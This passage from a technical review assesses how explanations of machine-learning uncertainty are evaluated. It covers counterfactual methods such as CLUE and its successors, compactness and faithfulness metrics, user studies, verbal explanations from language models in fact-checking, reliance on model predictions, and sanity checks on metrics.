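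Duplicate features cause trouble with either version. Suppose two blood tests measure the same thing, and either one reduces the uncertainty by 0.6 nats. A scan reduces it by a further 0.4. The Shapley values for the reduction are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the scan ranks first, but a hospital that can afford only one of the three should order a blood test. A better method is to choose the most useful feature, recalculate the contributions with that feature known, and then choose the next.

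### What a counterfactual has to satisfy

A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty looks like a remedy because it proposes a change to the input. Sokol and colleagues list the usual criteria for counterfactual explanations of predictions. The changed input should get the desired prediction, be close to the original and differ from it in few features. It should also be plausible (it resembles real data) and actionable (someone could make the change).

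For uncertainty, the first criterion becomes a fall in the uncertainty score. The others carry over, and a simple search balances the fall against the size of the change by minimising

uncertainty of the new input + λ × its distance from the original

where λ sets the price of moving away. In the thermometer example, the readings are 2 and 1 and the variance is the squared difference between them. With squared distance and λ = 1, the search stops at readings of 1.67 and 1.33, where the variance is 0.11. A smaller λ brings the readings closer together. The table compares this result with three inputs that have no variance at all.

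| New readings | Variance | Distance moved | Readings changed | Predictions of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.67, 1.33) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 2 | 6.33 and 5.67 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.71 | 2 | 6 and 6 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 and 8 |

The criteria conflict even in this small case. Removing all the variance with the smallest change gives (1.5, 1.5), but removing it by changing only one reading gives (1, 1) or (2, 2).

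Plausibility needs a measure separate from the model's uncertainty. Sokol and colleagues propose expressing most of the criteria through aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which works for explanations of predictions because high epistemic uncertainty suggests that an input is unlike the training data. But when a search already minimises uncertainty, low uncertainty is not independent evidence that its results are plausible. If the ensemble wrongly assigns low uncertainty to readings of (5, 5), far outside its training data, those readings would count as plausible.

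CLUE relies on its generative model to keep its examples plausible. Zhu and colleagues explain predictions more simply, by choosing the nearest training example with a different label. To explain uncertainty, the equivalent would be the nearest training example with low uncertainty. That example is real, but in sparse regions it may be far from the original input.

### Computational tests of CLUE and its successors

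The blurring tests described earlier gave conflicting evidence about the quality of maps made from CLUE's results. They didn't test whether the changed inputs themselves met the criteria above.

CLUE returns one changed input, although several changes may lower the uncertainty equally well. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore returns a set of changed inputs, all within a distance δ of the original in the generative model's latent space. It evaluates them by their uncertainty and by their distance from the original, in both latent space and input space.

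Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, found that many of the inputs in these sets were redundant. Ten near-copies of (1.5, 1.5) would do well on uncertainty, distance and plausibility, but the user would learn no more from all ten than from one. A set's diversity should therefore be judged separately. Their method, ∇-CLUE, searches for inputs that each lower the uncertainty in a different way.

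Ley and colleagues also address speed. GLAM-CLUE learns one transformation for a whole group of uncertain inputs and applies it in a single step, so it doesn't need a new search for each input. They report that all three of their methods overcome shortcomings of CLUE.

A shared transformation should also be tested on each input, because its average effect can hide failures. For example, adding 1 to thermometer 2's reading removes all the variance when the readings are (2, 1), but raises it from 0.04 to 0.64 when they are (2, 1.8).

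### Moving to an easier input

A counterfactual can meet all of these criteria and leave the original question unanswered. For readings of (2, 1), one model predicts 7 and the other 5. Both predict 6 at (1.5, 1.5), but this doesn't show which model was right about (2, 1). The search has found an easier input, where the models' different weights give the same prediction. The three inputs with zero variance in the table also have different predictions from one another (4, 6 and 8).

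Whether the change helps depends on why the original input was uncertain. If thermometer 1 is broken and the air is really at 1, then (1, 1) is the correct input, 4 is the right prediction, and repairing the sensor resolves the uncertainty. If both readings are accurate, the changed input describes a different day. Resolving the uncertainty then requires a training record in which the thermometers disagree. A single noise-free record with readings of (2, 1) and an outcome of 7 would fix the weights at 3 and 1, and both models would then predict 7 for the original input.

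The earlier digit that could be a 4 or a 9 poses the same problem. The network classifies a clean version of either with certainty, but the user still doesn't know which digit the writer meant. A set of counterfactuals that includes both is less misleading than a single clean 4, because it shows the user that the digit could be either.

When uncertainty is aleatoric, a counterfactual might show that a machine's output would be more predictable if the machine vibrated less. An engineer who can reduce the vibration can remedy the uncertainty in future output, but the forecast for the machine as it runs today remains just as uncertain.

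To test a remedy, the tester should carry out what the explanation suggests, such as collecting records, adding a feature or measuring again, and then recalculate the uncertainty for the original case, using any corrected readings. The tester also needs to compare the new prediction with the actual outcome, since an ensemble can become more certain and still be wrong.

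## Whether people understand the explanation and use it well

A remedy that works doesn't help if people misread the explanation that points to it, and they can misread an explanation even when it is short and they like it. Suppose an explanation attributes most of a turbine forecast's uncertainty to air temperature. An engineer reads it in two seconds and likes it, but thinks it means the temperature sensor is faulty and replaces a working sensor.

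Löfström and colleagues found that researchers often judge comprehensibility by how sparse an explanation is or how much mental effort it takes. But, as with the engineer, an explanation can be brief, correctly understood, preferred by users or helpful for making better decisions without being all four, so each needs a separate test.

### Brevity

Brevity is the only one of the four that a computer can score without any users. Schiller and colleagues found no earlier work that had measured it for uncertainty attributions. They call it compactness and justify it by the limits of human cognitive capacity. Their measure takes the absolute value of each contribution, divides it by the total to get a share pᵢ, and calculates the entropy of the shares:

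complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is zero if one feature has the entire attribution and ln n if all n features have equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy makes it easier to interpret, because it gives the number of equal contributions that would have the same entropy.

| Contributions of four features | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal features |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
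| (7, 1, 1, 1) | 0.940 | 2.6 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 1.386 | 4 |

The earlier repeatability table included this entropy for the wine data with dropout. The next table adds Schiller and colleagues' other results and gives the equivalent numbers in brackets, out of 11 for the wine data and 784 for the digits.

| Data and estimator | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | Shapley values | LIME |
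|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, dropout | 1.722 (5.6) | 1.704 (5.5) | 1.695 (5.4) | 2.378 (10.8) | 2.356 (10.5) |
| Wine quality, dropconnect | 1.689 (5.4) | 1.624 (5.1) | 1.567 (4.8) | 2.375 (10.8) | 2.357 (10.6) |
| Digits, dropout | 3.321 (28) | 3.954 (52) | 3.823 (46) | 4.043 (57) | not tested |
| Digits, dropconnect | 3.372 (29) | 3.748 (42) | 3.769 (43) | 3.964 (53) | not tested |

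Schiller and colleagues suggest that compactness may hardly matter for images but becomes more important for tables with many columns. That seems right, since a person can see 50 neighbouring pixels as a single pen stroke but has to read 50 column names one by one.

The compactness score doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct. If the contributions are (7, 1, 1, 1) and a method assigns the 7 to the wrong feature, the entropy stays the same. The score also depends on the scale. In the thermometer example, the diag scores of (4, 1) are variances, which give an 80–20 split and an equivalent number of 1.6. Expressed as standard deviations, the same disagreement is (2, 1), which gives a 67–33 split and an equivalent number of 1.9. Methods should therefore report their contributions in the same unit before anyone compares their compactness.

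A short explanation misleads when the uncertainty is spread over many features. Suppose 11 sensors each contribute 1 to a variance of 11, and the screen shows only three of them. An engineer who eliminates those three contributions still has a variance of 8. For another forecast, the top three sensors might account for 10 of the 11, but the screen would look much the same. Adding a line for the omitted sensors, such as "eight other sensors: 8 of 11", solves this problem. If some omitted contributions are negative, they need a separate line from the positive ones, because contributions of +6 and −6 would otherwise appear as zero.

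The lowest possible entropy is therefore the wrong target, and a planted-source test could provide a better one. If the tester makes five features equally responsible for the uncertainty, a good explanation should have an equivalent number of about 5. A score of 2 would mean that the explanation omits real sources, and 11 would mean that it attributes the uncertainty to too many features.

### Predicting when the model will be certain

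Researchers often test understanding by forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a new input. *Getting a CLUE* reports such a study of CLUE, which changes an uncertain input into a similar one that the model is more certain about.

The study used two models, one that predicted students' academic performance and one that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. Each question showed a profile on which the model was uncertain, a profile on which it was certain, and a new profile. Participants predicted whether the model would be certain about the new one. Four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning took part, and each person answered 18 questions. The groups differed only in where the certain profile came from.

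| Source of the certain profile | Correct answers out of 180 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 148 | 82.2% |
| Matched by hand by other people | 112 | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 111 | 61.7% |
| One step along the slope of the uncertainty | 95 | 52.8% |

CLUE's lead is large, but the published p-values overstate how certain it is. They range from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁹, roughly what one gets by treating all 180 answers in a group as independent. The paper acknowledges that the answers may not be independent. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, 180 answers carry only as much information as 67 independent ones. CLUE's lead over the hand-matched profiles would then have a p-value of about 0.01, which is still fairly good evidence.

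The paper also concludes that the slope-based profiles mislead people, because people gave fewer correct answers with them than with random profiles (95 versus 111). The evidence for this claim is much weaker, since the difference has a p-value of about 0.09 even if every answer is independent.

The task measures whether people can predict the model's certainty, but not whether they know the reason for it. In the sample question, the uncertain and certain profiles differ in race, earlier reoffending and number of prior convictions. The new profile matches the certain one in the last two. A participant can answer by noticing the resemblance, without knowing which of the three differences affects the model's certainty.

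The students also made no decisions about anyone. They stood in for machine learning practitioners. The survey showed only one pair of profiles per question because people without expertise in college admissions or criminal justice would have found more pairs hard to follow. A judge or an admissions officer might learn more from several examples, or might distrust a model that becomes more certain when a person's race changes.

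### Words that lower a classifier's confidence

Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, tested a simpler kind of explanation on crowd workers. They ranked the words in a text by contribution to the predicted class and used those with negative contributions to explain the uncertainty. In their example, a classifier rates a film review as positive with 69% confidence. Removing "dreadful" and "hard" raises its confidence to 93%.

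Negative contributions were a poor guide to uncertainty in the house-price example, but they are a reasonable guide for a two-class classifier, because entropy falls whenever the probability of the predicted class rises.

The workers did two tasks. In one, they saw the most important words and guessed which class the model had predicted. In the other, they saw the prediction and its confidence and judged whether removing the uncertain words would raise the confidence. The table averages the published accuracies over two language models and two ways of scoring words.

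| Texts | Guessing the predicted class | Judging the effect of removing uncertain words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69% | 86% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 77% | 87% |
| Politicians' tweets | 72% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations of uncertainty better than explanations of the predicted class, but the two tasks aren't equally hard. The uncertain words are by definition those that lower the model's confidence, so removing them will usually raise it. If confidence rises in 85 of 100 texts, a worker who always answers "yes" scores 85% without reading anything. A fairer version would also test the removal of other words, so that confidence rises in only half of the cases.

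General knowledge of English may also have helped. People don't need to understand the classifier to tell that "dreadful" doesn't fit a positive review. It is less obvious which words count against a party in a tweet, which could be why the advantage disappears for tweets.

Most of the workers (71%) also said they wanted uncertainty explanations in addition to explanations of the predicted class. They judged that 72.6% of the uncertainty explanations identified the words that largely limited the model's confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the explanations 4.0 on average when words were scored with sampled Shapley values and 3.7 when words were scored by leaving out one at a time.

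These figures show that people found the explanations plausible and were willing to see more of them. They are weak evidence that the explanations were right, because the workers couldn't see what the classifier was responding to. It would help to compare the workers' judgements with how much removing the words changes the classifier's confidence. If, for example, removing them raised confidence by 20 percentage points for the explanations that workers approved and by 5 for the others, the workers' approval would carry some information about the model.

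### What a confidence figure leaves out

A sceptic might ask why users need an explanation if the model already reports how confident it is. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, compared the two. They asked 112 crowd workers to predict whether a person earns more than $100,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. The workers gave a first answer, saw some help from a model and then gave a final answer. After 12 practice profiles with feedback, each worker judged 16 more. There were four levels of help:

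- the model's prediction alone
- the prediction and the model's confidence in it
- all of this, plus how often the model's predictions of each outcome are correct
- all of this, plus feature attributions for the individual prediction and for the model as a whole

The researchers selected profiles on which the model was right 75% of the time, about as often as the workers were on their own. When workers saw only the prediction, their final answers were not significantly more accurate than the model's. Answers in the other three groups were more accurate than the model's, but accuracy was no higher with the explanations than with the confidence figure.

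The explanations improved some results in a final test of understanding. In the group with explanations, 64.3% correctly identified the feature that had most influenced the prediction for a particular person, compared with no one in the other three groups. The group with explanations was also the only one to do significantly better than the prediction-only group at choosing which changes to a profile would alter the prediction, and at guessing the model's prediction for a new profile. No group did better at spotting the model's mistakes.

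The zero is surprising, because random guesses by more than 80 people should have produced at least a few correct answers. The workers without explanations probably shared a wrong idea of how the model works, and seeing a confidence figure gave them no reason to revise it. However, the 64.3% may somewhat overstate how much the explanations help. It comes from a single question, and people in that group had to pass a short quiz on reading the attribution plots to take part, while the other groups did not.

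Papantonis and Belle explained the model's predictions but not its uncertainty. If the model is 62% confident that someone earns more than $100,000, the worker can't learn from the figure or the attribution whether the doubt comes from an unusual occupation or from variation in salaries among people with the same profile. Testing whether that information is useful would require a fifth group that also sees an uncertainty attribution.

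### How rarely studies measure decisions

The studies of CLUE and of uncertain words explained uncertainty without measuring decisions, and the salary study, which did measure decisions, did not explain uncertainty. This gap is typical of the field. Löfström and colleagues recorded whether each of the 46 papers in their survey involved real users, simulated users or none, and they conclude that most overlook how people perceive and use the explanations.

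The few exceptions are mostly in healthcare and human-computer interaction. They often rely on qualitative judgements or ask experts whether the explanation agrees with what they know about the subject. But a radiologist might accept a blurred region as the reason for an uncertain diagnosis even if the uncertainty came from a hospital's label in the corner of the image.

The survey includes only peer-reviewed papers published by April 2025, but a more recent review reached a similar conclusion. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 papers and found little empirical evidence on how uncertainty affects trust, reliance and decisions, whether or not the system communicates it.

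New user studies don't necessarily fill the gap. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimate house prices with a model's help and see different types of counterfactuals. The task is realistic and has a measurable outcome, but the counterfactuals explain the predicted price, not the uncertainty about it.

### Reasons stated in words

A language model can explain its uncertainty in words, so users don't have to interpret a list of numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the usual expressions of uncertainty, such as a percentage or a phrase like "I am not sure", can't show where the uncertainty comes from. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) add in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* that such phrases often don't match the model's actual uncertainty and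 can overstate its confidence.

They developed a method for fact-checkers, who have to decide whether a claim is true when their sources may contradict each other. (The method is also called CLUE, but it has nothing to do with the counterfactual method.) It takes a claim and two passages of evidence and works in four steps:

1. The language model assigns probabilities to three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The entropy of these probabilities is the uncertainty score.
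2. The method finds pairs of phrases that matter to the answer, using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it links one word to another.
3. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The original model receives the three most important pairs, gives its verdict and explains how they affect its confidence.

In one variant, the pairs simply appear in the prompt. Another also steers the model's attention towards these phrases while it writes.

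Explanations in words must also be faithful, which means the reasons they give must match what drives the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model writes that it is unsure because two studies disagree about a drug's dose. If its entropy is high only because it doesn't recognise the drug's name, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the studies do disagree and the explanation is clear and helpful. A fact-checker who resolves the disagreement won't make the model any less uncertain. Feature attributions can be unfaithful too, but they are at least calculated from the model's outputs or internal workings, while a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything.

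Sun and colleagues test this by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input. They measure how much the entropy changes, in either direction, and check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the two:

r = (mean change when mentioned − mean change when not mentioned) / standard deviation of the changes × √(m(1 − m))

Here m is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word. Suppose half of them do, and the entropy changes by 0.12 nats on average when explanations mention the word and by 0.10 when they don't, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If only 10% of explanations mentioned the word, the same difference would give 0.06. Scores for explanations that rarely mention inserted words therefore can't be compared directly with scores for those that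 often do.

The experiments used three language models and 600 claims from each of two datasets, one about health and one closer to everyday fact-checking. For comparison, Sun and colleagues asked the same models to point out conflicting or supporting phrases without giving them the pairs. These plain explanations had negative scores in all six settings, from −0.03 to −0.13, which means they mentioned influential words less often than unimportant ones. With the pairs in the prompt, no score was negative. Steering raised the highest score to 0.102, compared with −0.080 for the plain explanation in the same setting, and four of the six scores with steering were significantly above zero.

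This is a clear improvement over explanations that were a misleading guide to the model's entropy. But a correlation of 0.102 is still weak, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in how much the entropy changes. Even the best language model mentioned at most 44% of the pairs it received in its explanations, and about 20% of the pairs it mentioned had not been in its input.

Like the earlier noise test for feature attributions, this test doesn't distinguish a rise in uncertainty from a fall, so an explanation passes if it mentions the word, even if it gets the effect backwards. Testing with random adjectives also provides little evidence about the conflicts that the explanations are supposed to reveal. A more direct test would be to edit the passages to remove the stated conflict, then check whether the entropy falls further than it does after an equally large edit elsewhere. In the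 drug example, the tester would make both studies report the same dose. If the entropy hardly changed, the stated reason would be wrong.

Sun and colleagues also measure how often the explanation logically implies the verdict, as judged by a separate model. This is desirable in an explanation of a verdict, but a questionable goal when the model is unsure. If the model gives "supports" a probability of 45% and "refutes" 40%, an honest explanation should include good reasons against the verdict, so it might score worse than a one-sided one.

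Readers rated the new method's explanations as more helpful, informative and consistent with the input than the plain ones, and less redundant. But one of the method's two variants was more faithful and the other more plausible, so a developer who chose between them by readers' preference would have picked the less faithful one.

### What a developer, a clinician and a patient need

A single explanation of uncertainty rarely suits everyone who needs it. Ley and colleagues mention that experts can use explanations to focus on the features that the model identifies as unusual, and practitioners can audit the model with a summary of many uncertain cases. *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025), which discusses medical AI, distinguishes clinicians from patients. Clinicians work under time pressure and need uncertainty presented in a form that supports a decision, while patients need to understand their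 risks and options without unnecessary alarm.

Suppose a model's grade for a retinal photograph is uncertain, partly because the image is blurred and partly because the training data included few patients over 80.

| Person | Useful explanation | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Among 500 uncertain images, age over 80 is the most common source of epistemic uncertainty | New training images of older patients make the next model more accurate |
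| Clinician | Blur in this image accounts for most of the uncertainty, and the patient's age for the rest | The clinician takes a new photograph and examines the eye in person if the doubt remains |
| Patient | The picture wasn't clear enough for a reliable result, so we need another one | The patient knows that there is no diagnosis yet and comes back for the new photograph |

The clinician's explanation would be of little use to the developer, who can't see a pattern in one case. The developer's explanation wouldn't help the clinician either, because training data can't be added during an appointment. The engineer from the start of this section had a similar problem. The explanation included the temperature, but not whether the sensor or the training data needed attention.

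Fan says that explanations for patients should be reassuring as well as interpretable. Reassurance is a risky criterion, because a patient with a 30% chance of a serious disease should be more worried than one with a 1% chance. An explanation that calms both equally has failed the patient at higher risk. A better test than asking patients how reassured they feel would be to ask them afterwards what they think their risk is and what they plan to do next.

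Förster and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations are worthwhile for medical diagnoses, while simpler ones may be enough when little is at risk. They also point out that a decision can affect people who never see the explanation, such as patients or insurers. Measuring only direct users' satisfaction would miss any harm to these people.

### Trusting the model in the right cases

Explanations of uncertainty should lead to appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the model where it is reliable and are more cautious where it isn't. An explanation that makes people distrust every prediction doesn't do this. Förster and colleagues note that users rely too much on unreliable systems and too little on dependable ones, and that the usual explanations haven't solved the problem.

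An explanation's effect on decisions can be large even if average trust stays the same. Suppose a model grades 100 retinal photographs. Its uncertainty is low for 70 of them, and it grades 66 of those correctly. Its uncertainty is high for the other 30, and it grades only 12 of those correctly. A doctor working alone grades 70% of each group correctly.

| What the doctor does | Wrong predictions followed | Correct predictions rejected | Correct decisions |
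|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every prediction | 22 of 22 | 0 of 78 | 78 |
| Ignores the model | 0 of 22 | 78 of 78 | 70 |
| Follows a random 70 predictions | about 15 of 22 | about 23 of 78 | about 76 |
| Follows the 70 with low uncertainty | 4 of 22 | 12 of 78 | 87 |

("Rejected" here means the doctor decides without the model, even if the two would have agreed.) The last two doctors follow the model equally often, but one makes 11 more correct decisions. A study that reports only average trust or average agreement would not detect the difference.

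The doctor in the last row needs only the uncertainty score, so an explanation is worth reading only if it raises the total above 87. It could do so by showing that 10 of the 30 uncertain photographs are merely blurred. If the doctor retakes those and the model then grades nine of them correctly, the total rises to 89. Studies should therefore compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the score. If the comparison group saw neither, the explanation's measured benefit would include the effect of the score.

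Papantonis and Belle's salary study gives some reason for caution. Workers who saw only the prediction and the model's confidence reported relying on the model 9.8% more when its confidence was high. In the other groups, including the one that saw explanations, reported reliance hardly varied with the model's confidence. When both the worker and the model were confident, accuracy dropped by a small but significant amount after the worker saw the explanation. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the workers relied on the model too much or had too much information to process.

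Their data also show that reliance is hard to measure. In 29% of the trials in which the worker and the model agreed, the worker rated their reliance on the model below 3 on a 1-to-7 scale. These workers had mostly reached the same answer by themselves. Recording an answer before and after the model's help, as this study did, shows how often people changed their minds. Comparing both answers with the outcome shows whether they were right to do so.

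*Improving understanding and trust in AI* predicts that counterfactuals with ranges of values will increase reliance on the model the most. For explanations of uncertainty, greater reliance would be desirable only when the model's predictions are correct.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* proposes withholding an explanation when the epistemic uncertainty is high, to prevent misplaced trust. This makes sense for explanations of predictions, since the reasons for an unreliable prediction may be unreliable too. But if a system applied the same rule to explanations of uncertainty, users would get no help in the cases where they want to know why the model is unsure. The system could instead withhold only the explanation of the prediction and still explain the uncertainty.

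An explanation can also change people's behaviour just by being there. A study could check for this by showing some of the doctors uncertainty maps from other photographs. If these doctors follow and reject the same predictions as those who see the correct maps, the content of the explanation made no difference to their decisions.

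## Whether the metrics agree and can be trusted

Suppose an engineer compares two explanation methods on 100 turbine forecasts and keeps the one with the better feature-flipping score. The choice was luck if another 100 forecasts would have reversed the result. Even if the result never changes, the choice may still be wrong if the score rewards something other than faithfulness.

A reliable metric gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone isn't enough. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) took this distinction from psychological testing and applied it to metrics for saliency maps, which are feature attributions for the pixels of an image. They couldn't test validity directly because nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, so they tested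 reliability instead.

### Four checks on a metric

Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods. They checked whether the images agreed on the ranking, whether different methods scored well on the same images, and whether different metrics of faithfulness agreed. Schiller and colleagues adapted these checks to uncertainty attributions and added a measure of spread:

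- Inter-method reliability is the rank correlation between two methods' scores across the test inputs. It is high if the same inputs score well with every method.
- Ranking consistency is the rank correlation between two inputs' scores across the methods. It is high if every input puts the methods in the same order.
- The average coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores across inputs divided by their mean, averaged over the methods.
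- Internal consistency reliability is the rank correlation between two metrics that are meant to measure the same property, calculated for one method at a time.

Suppose method A has flipping areas of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 on three inputs, and method B has 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. A ranks first on every input, so the ranking consistency is 1. But A's areas rise from the first input to the third while B's fall, so the inter-method reliability is −1. Someone who only wants to choose between A and B can ignore the inter-method reliability.

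*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats high inter-method reliability as good, because every method explains the same model. Schiller and colleagues say that a low value needn't mean the metric has failed. Their view is more convincing, since a high value can come from the inputs alone. Tomsett and colleagues ran one test that removed the most relevant pixels first and a second that removed the least relevant first. A good map should produce a large drop in confidence in the first test and a small drop in the second, yet for Shapley-based maps the two drops had a correlation of 0.77. The model probably loses confidence quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed.

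### Results on wine and digits

Schiller and colleagues ran the checks on the wine data and the handwritten digits. They used small networks, with two hidden layers of 50 units for the wine data and two convolutional blocks followed by two linear layers for the digits. They split each dataset into five folds and scored 100 randomly chosen test inputs per fold, 500 in total. The table gives the wine result first, then the digits result.

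| Metric | Inter-method reliability | Ranking consistency | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 0.821 / 0.036 | 0.845 / 0.261 | 0.17 / 1.20 |
| Relative input stability (RIS) | 0.074 / 0.399 | 0.136 / 0.280 | 8.86 / 21.58 |
| Relative rank improvement (RRI) | 0.293 / 0.503 | 0.618 / 0.025 | 1.40 / 8.06 |
| Uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS), cosine | 0.021 / 0.048 | 0.787 / 0.787 | 0.15 / 0.05 |
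| Complexity | 0.279 / 0.656 | 0.766 / 0.553 | 0.02 / 0.14 |

Feature flipping ranked the methods consistently on the wine data but not on the digits, and even the 0.845 for wine is less impressive than it looks. Schiller and colleagues count each combination of uncertainty estimator and attribution method as a separate method, which makes ten for the wine data. All five dropconnect combinations had lower average areas than all five dropout ones. If the dropconnect group came first for every wine and the order within each group were random, the ranking consistency would already be 0.76. Much of the agreement may therefore reflect differences between the estimators, whose areas aren't comparable.

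Tomsett and colleagues tested five methods of making maps for a network that classified small photographs. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the ranking of the methods was from image to image. When there are many images and all the methods are ranked on each, alpha is almost the same as the average rank correlation between images. Alpha was never above 0.48, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

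The average can still show which method is better when agreement between inputs is low. Suppose method A beats method B on 55% of inputs. Two randomly chosen inputs then agree barely more often than chance, and the ranking consistency is only 0.01. Over 10,000 inputs, A's lead would still be unmistakable. Over 500 inputs, it would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is evidence that A is better but not conclusive. Ranking consistency matters more to a user who wants to know whether one particular explanation is good.

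We can compare the average scores using their standard error. As a fraction of the average, this is the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of 500, if we treat the inputs as independent. For feature flipping on the wine data, it is 0.7%. LIME and sampled Shapley values had areas 6% to 9% larger than the best method's, so that difference is real. On the digits, the standard error is 5.4%. Testing all the methods on the same inputs usually cancels some of the noise, but the inter-method reliability here is only 0.036, so it cancels hardly any. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 7.6%, and methods with the same estimator differed by less than 5%. GradientSHAP's narrow win on the digits is therefore no evidence that it is more faithful.

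RIS has a much bigger problem. Its scores are never negative, so with 500 inputs the coefficient of variation can't exceed about 22.4, which it reaches when a single input accounts for the whole total. The coefficient for the digits is 21.6, close to that limit. For the wine data it is 8.9, the value we would get if about six of the 500 wines shared the total equally and the rest scored zero. Schiller and colleagues themselves consider the average unsuitable for this metric.

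### Reliable but not valid

Reliability checks can rule out a bad metric, but they can't show that the remaining ones measure the right thing. For example, a metric that scored each method by the length of its name would have a ranking consistency of 1 on any dataset, because it would always rank the methods in the same order.

Tomsett and colleagues tested an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network. It got the best score when they removed the least relevant pixels first. A faithfulness metric should never give its best score to a map that doesn't depend on the model.

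Testing validity requires explanations whose quality is known in advance. Conti and colleagues did this for k-stability, their measure of how far down a ranking can be trusted. They created synthetic data with known feature importances between 0 and 0.4, then added more features so that the importances were closer together. This made the ranking harder to establish, and k fell, as a valid measure should. The noise experiment behind F-Fidelity follows the same principle.

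### Two metrics for conveyance

RRI tracks whether a disturbed feature moves up the ranking, and UCS compares the attribution with a formula. Both are supposed to measure conveyance, but on the wine data the correlations between their scores range only from −0.106 to 0.087. Schiller and colleagues take this as a sign that the two metrics complement each other.

That may be right, but a valid metric and a random number would also have a correlation near zero. We can't tell which is the case from the wine data because the scores have so little room to vary. LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all averaged close to the highest possible RRI, so the differences between wines mostly depend on which feature happened to just miss first place. LIME's scores are similarly bunched near the bottom of the scale, and the rankings from sampled Shapley values are nearly random. We should expect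 correlations near zero in all these cases, even if RRI and UCS measure the same thing.

Random noise in the metrics also lowers the correlation between them. Suppose RRI is measured twice on the same digits, with new random patches each time, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.25. If repeated UCS measurements have a correlation of 0.81, the highest correlation we can expect between RRI and UCS is √(0.25 × 0.81) = 0.45. Tomsett and colleagues left out this test-retest check because neither their network nor their explanation methods involved any randomness. Monte Carlo dropout is random, so any study of uncertainty attributions that uses it should include the check. The repeatability metric doesn't replace this check because it compares explanations, not the scores that a metric gives them.

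Both metrics rank LIME and sampled Shapley values as the worst methods on the wine data. This agreement is some evidence that both metrics are informative, though it is based on only five methods.

RRI is also questionable in itself, because disturbing a feature raises its diag score whether or not the prediction becomes more uncertain. A list of squared standardised feature values would therefore have an RRI close to the maximum, even though, like an edge detector's output, it doesn't depend on the models.

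An experiment with deliberately faulty explanations could decide between the two readings. The tester would start from a correct explanation of an ensemble that disagrees strongly about some features and hardly at all about others, then mix in increasing amounts of each fault:

| Fault mixed into the explanation | RRI | UCS |
|---|---|---|
| Squared feature values that ignore the models | Stays high | Should fall |
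| Contributions that don't change when a feature is disturbed | Falls to zero | Stays the same, because it uses only the original input |

If UCS falls as predicted, the metrics detect different faults and are complementary, provided that a method has to pass both. But UCS could stay high for the squared values, because the correct contributions also grow with the square of a feature's value. In that case, neither metric can rule out an explanation that doesn't depend on the models.

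### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test to detect explanations that don't depend on the model. The tester replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. The tester can randomize the whole network at once, one more layer at each step, or each layer separately. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on slopes has to change with the weights. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, an explanation that stays the same is probably generic and reveals little about how the model produces its outputs.

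Neither passing nor failing the randomization test is conclusive. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights, and cites studies in which the outcome depended on the task and the network. Passing is weak evidence too, because a list of random numbers would also pass, since it changes every time.

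Schiller and colleagues' table of metrics from earlier work on uncertainty attributions contains no randomisation check. However, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) ran one in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, on the spread of explanations across random passes or ensemble members. They regard this spread as uncertainty about the explanation, but it is also the covariance method's diag summary. Of the three attribution methods they tested, Integrated Gradients comes closest to meeting the covariance method's conditions.

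They randomised weights layer by layer, starting near the input, and also trained networks on random labels, expecting the spread to increase in both cases. On a dataset of California house prices, deep ensembles passed all four tests, while dropout, dropconnect and Flipout (a type of Bayesian neural network) together passed three of twelve. These results don't establish that ensembles are better, because an increase is the wrong requirement for an uncertainty attribution. If the altered networks all predict nearly the same number, the ensemble variance falls, and a faithful attribution has to fall with it.

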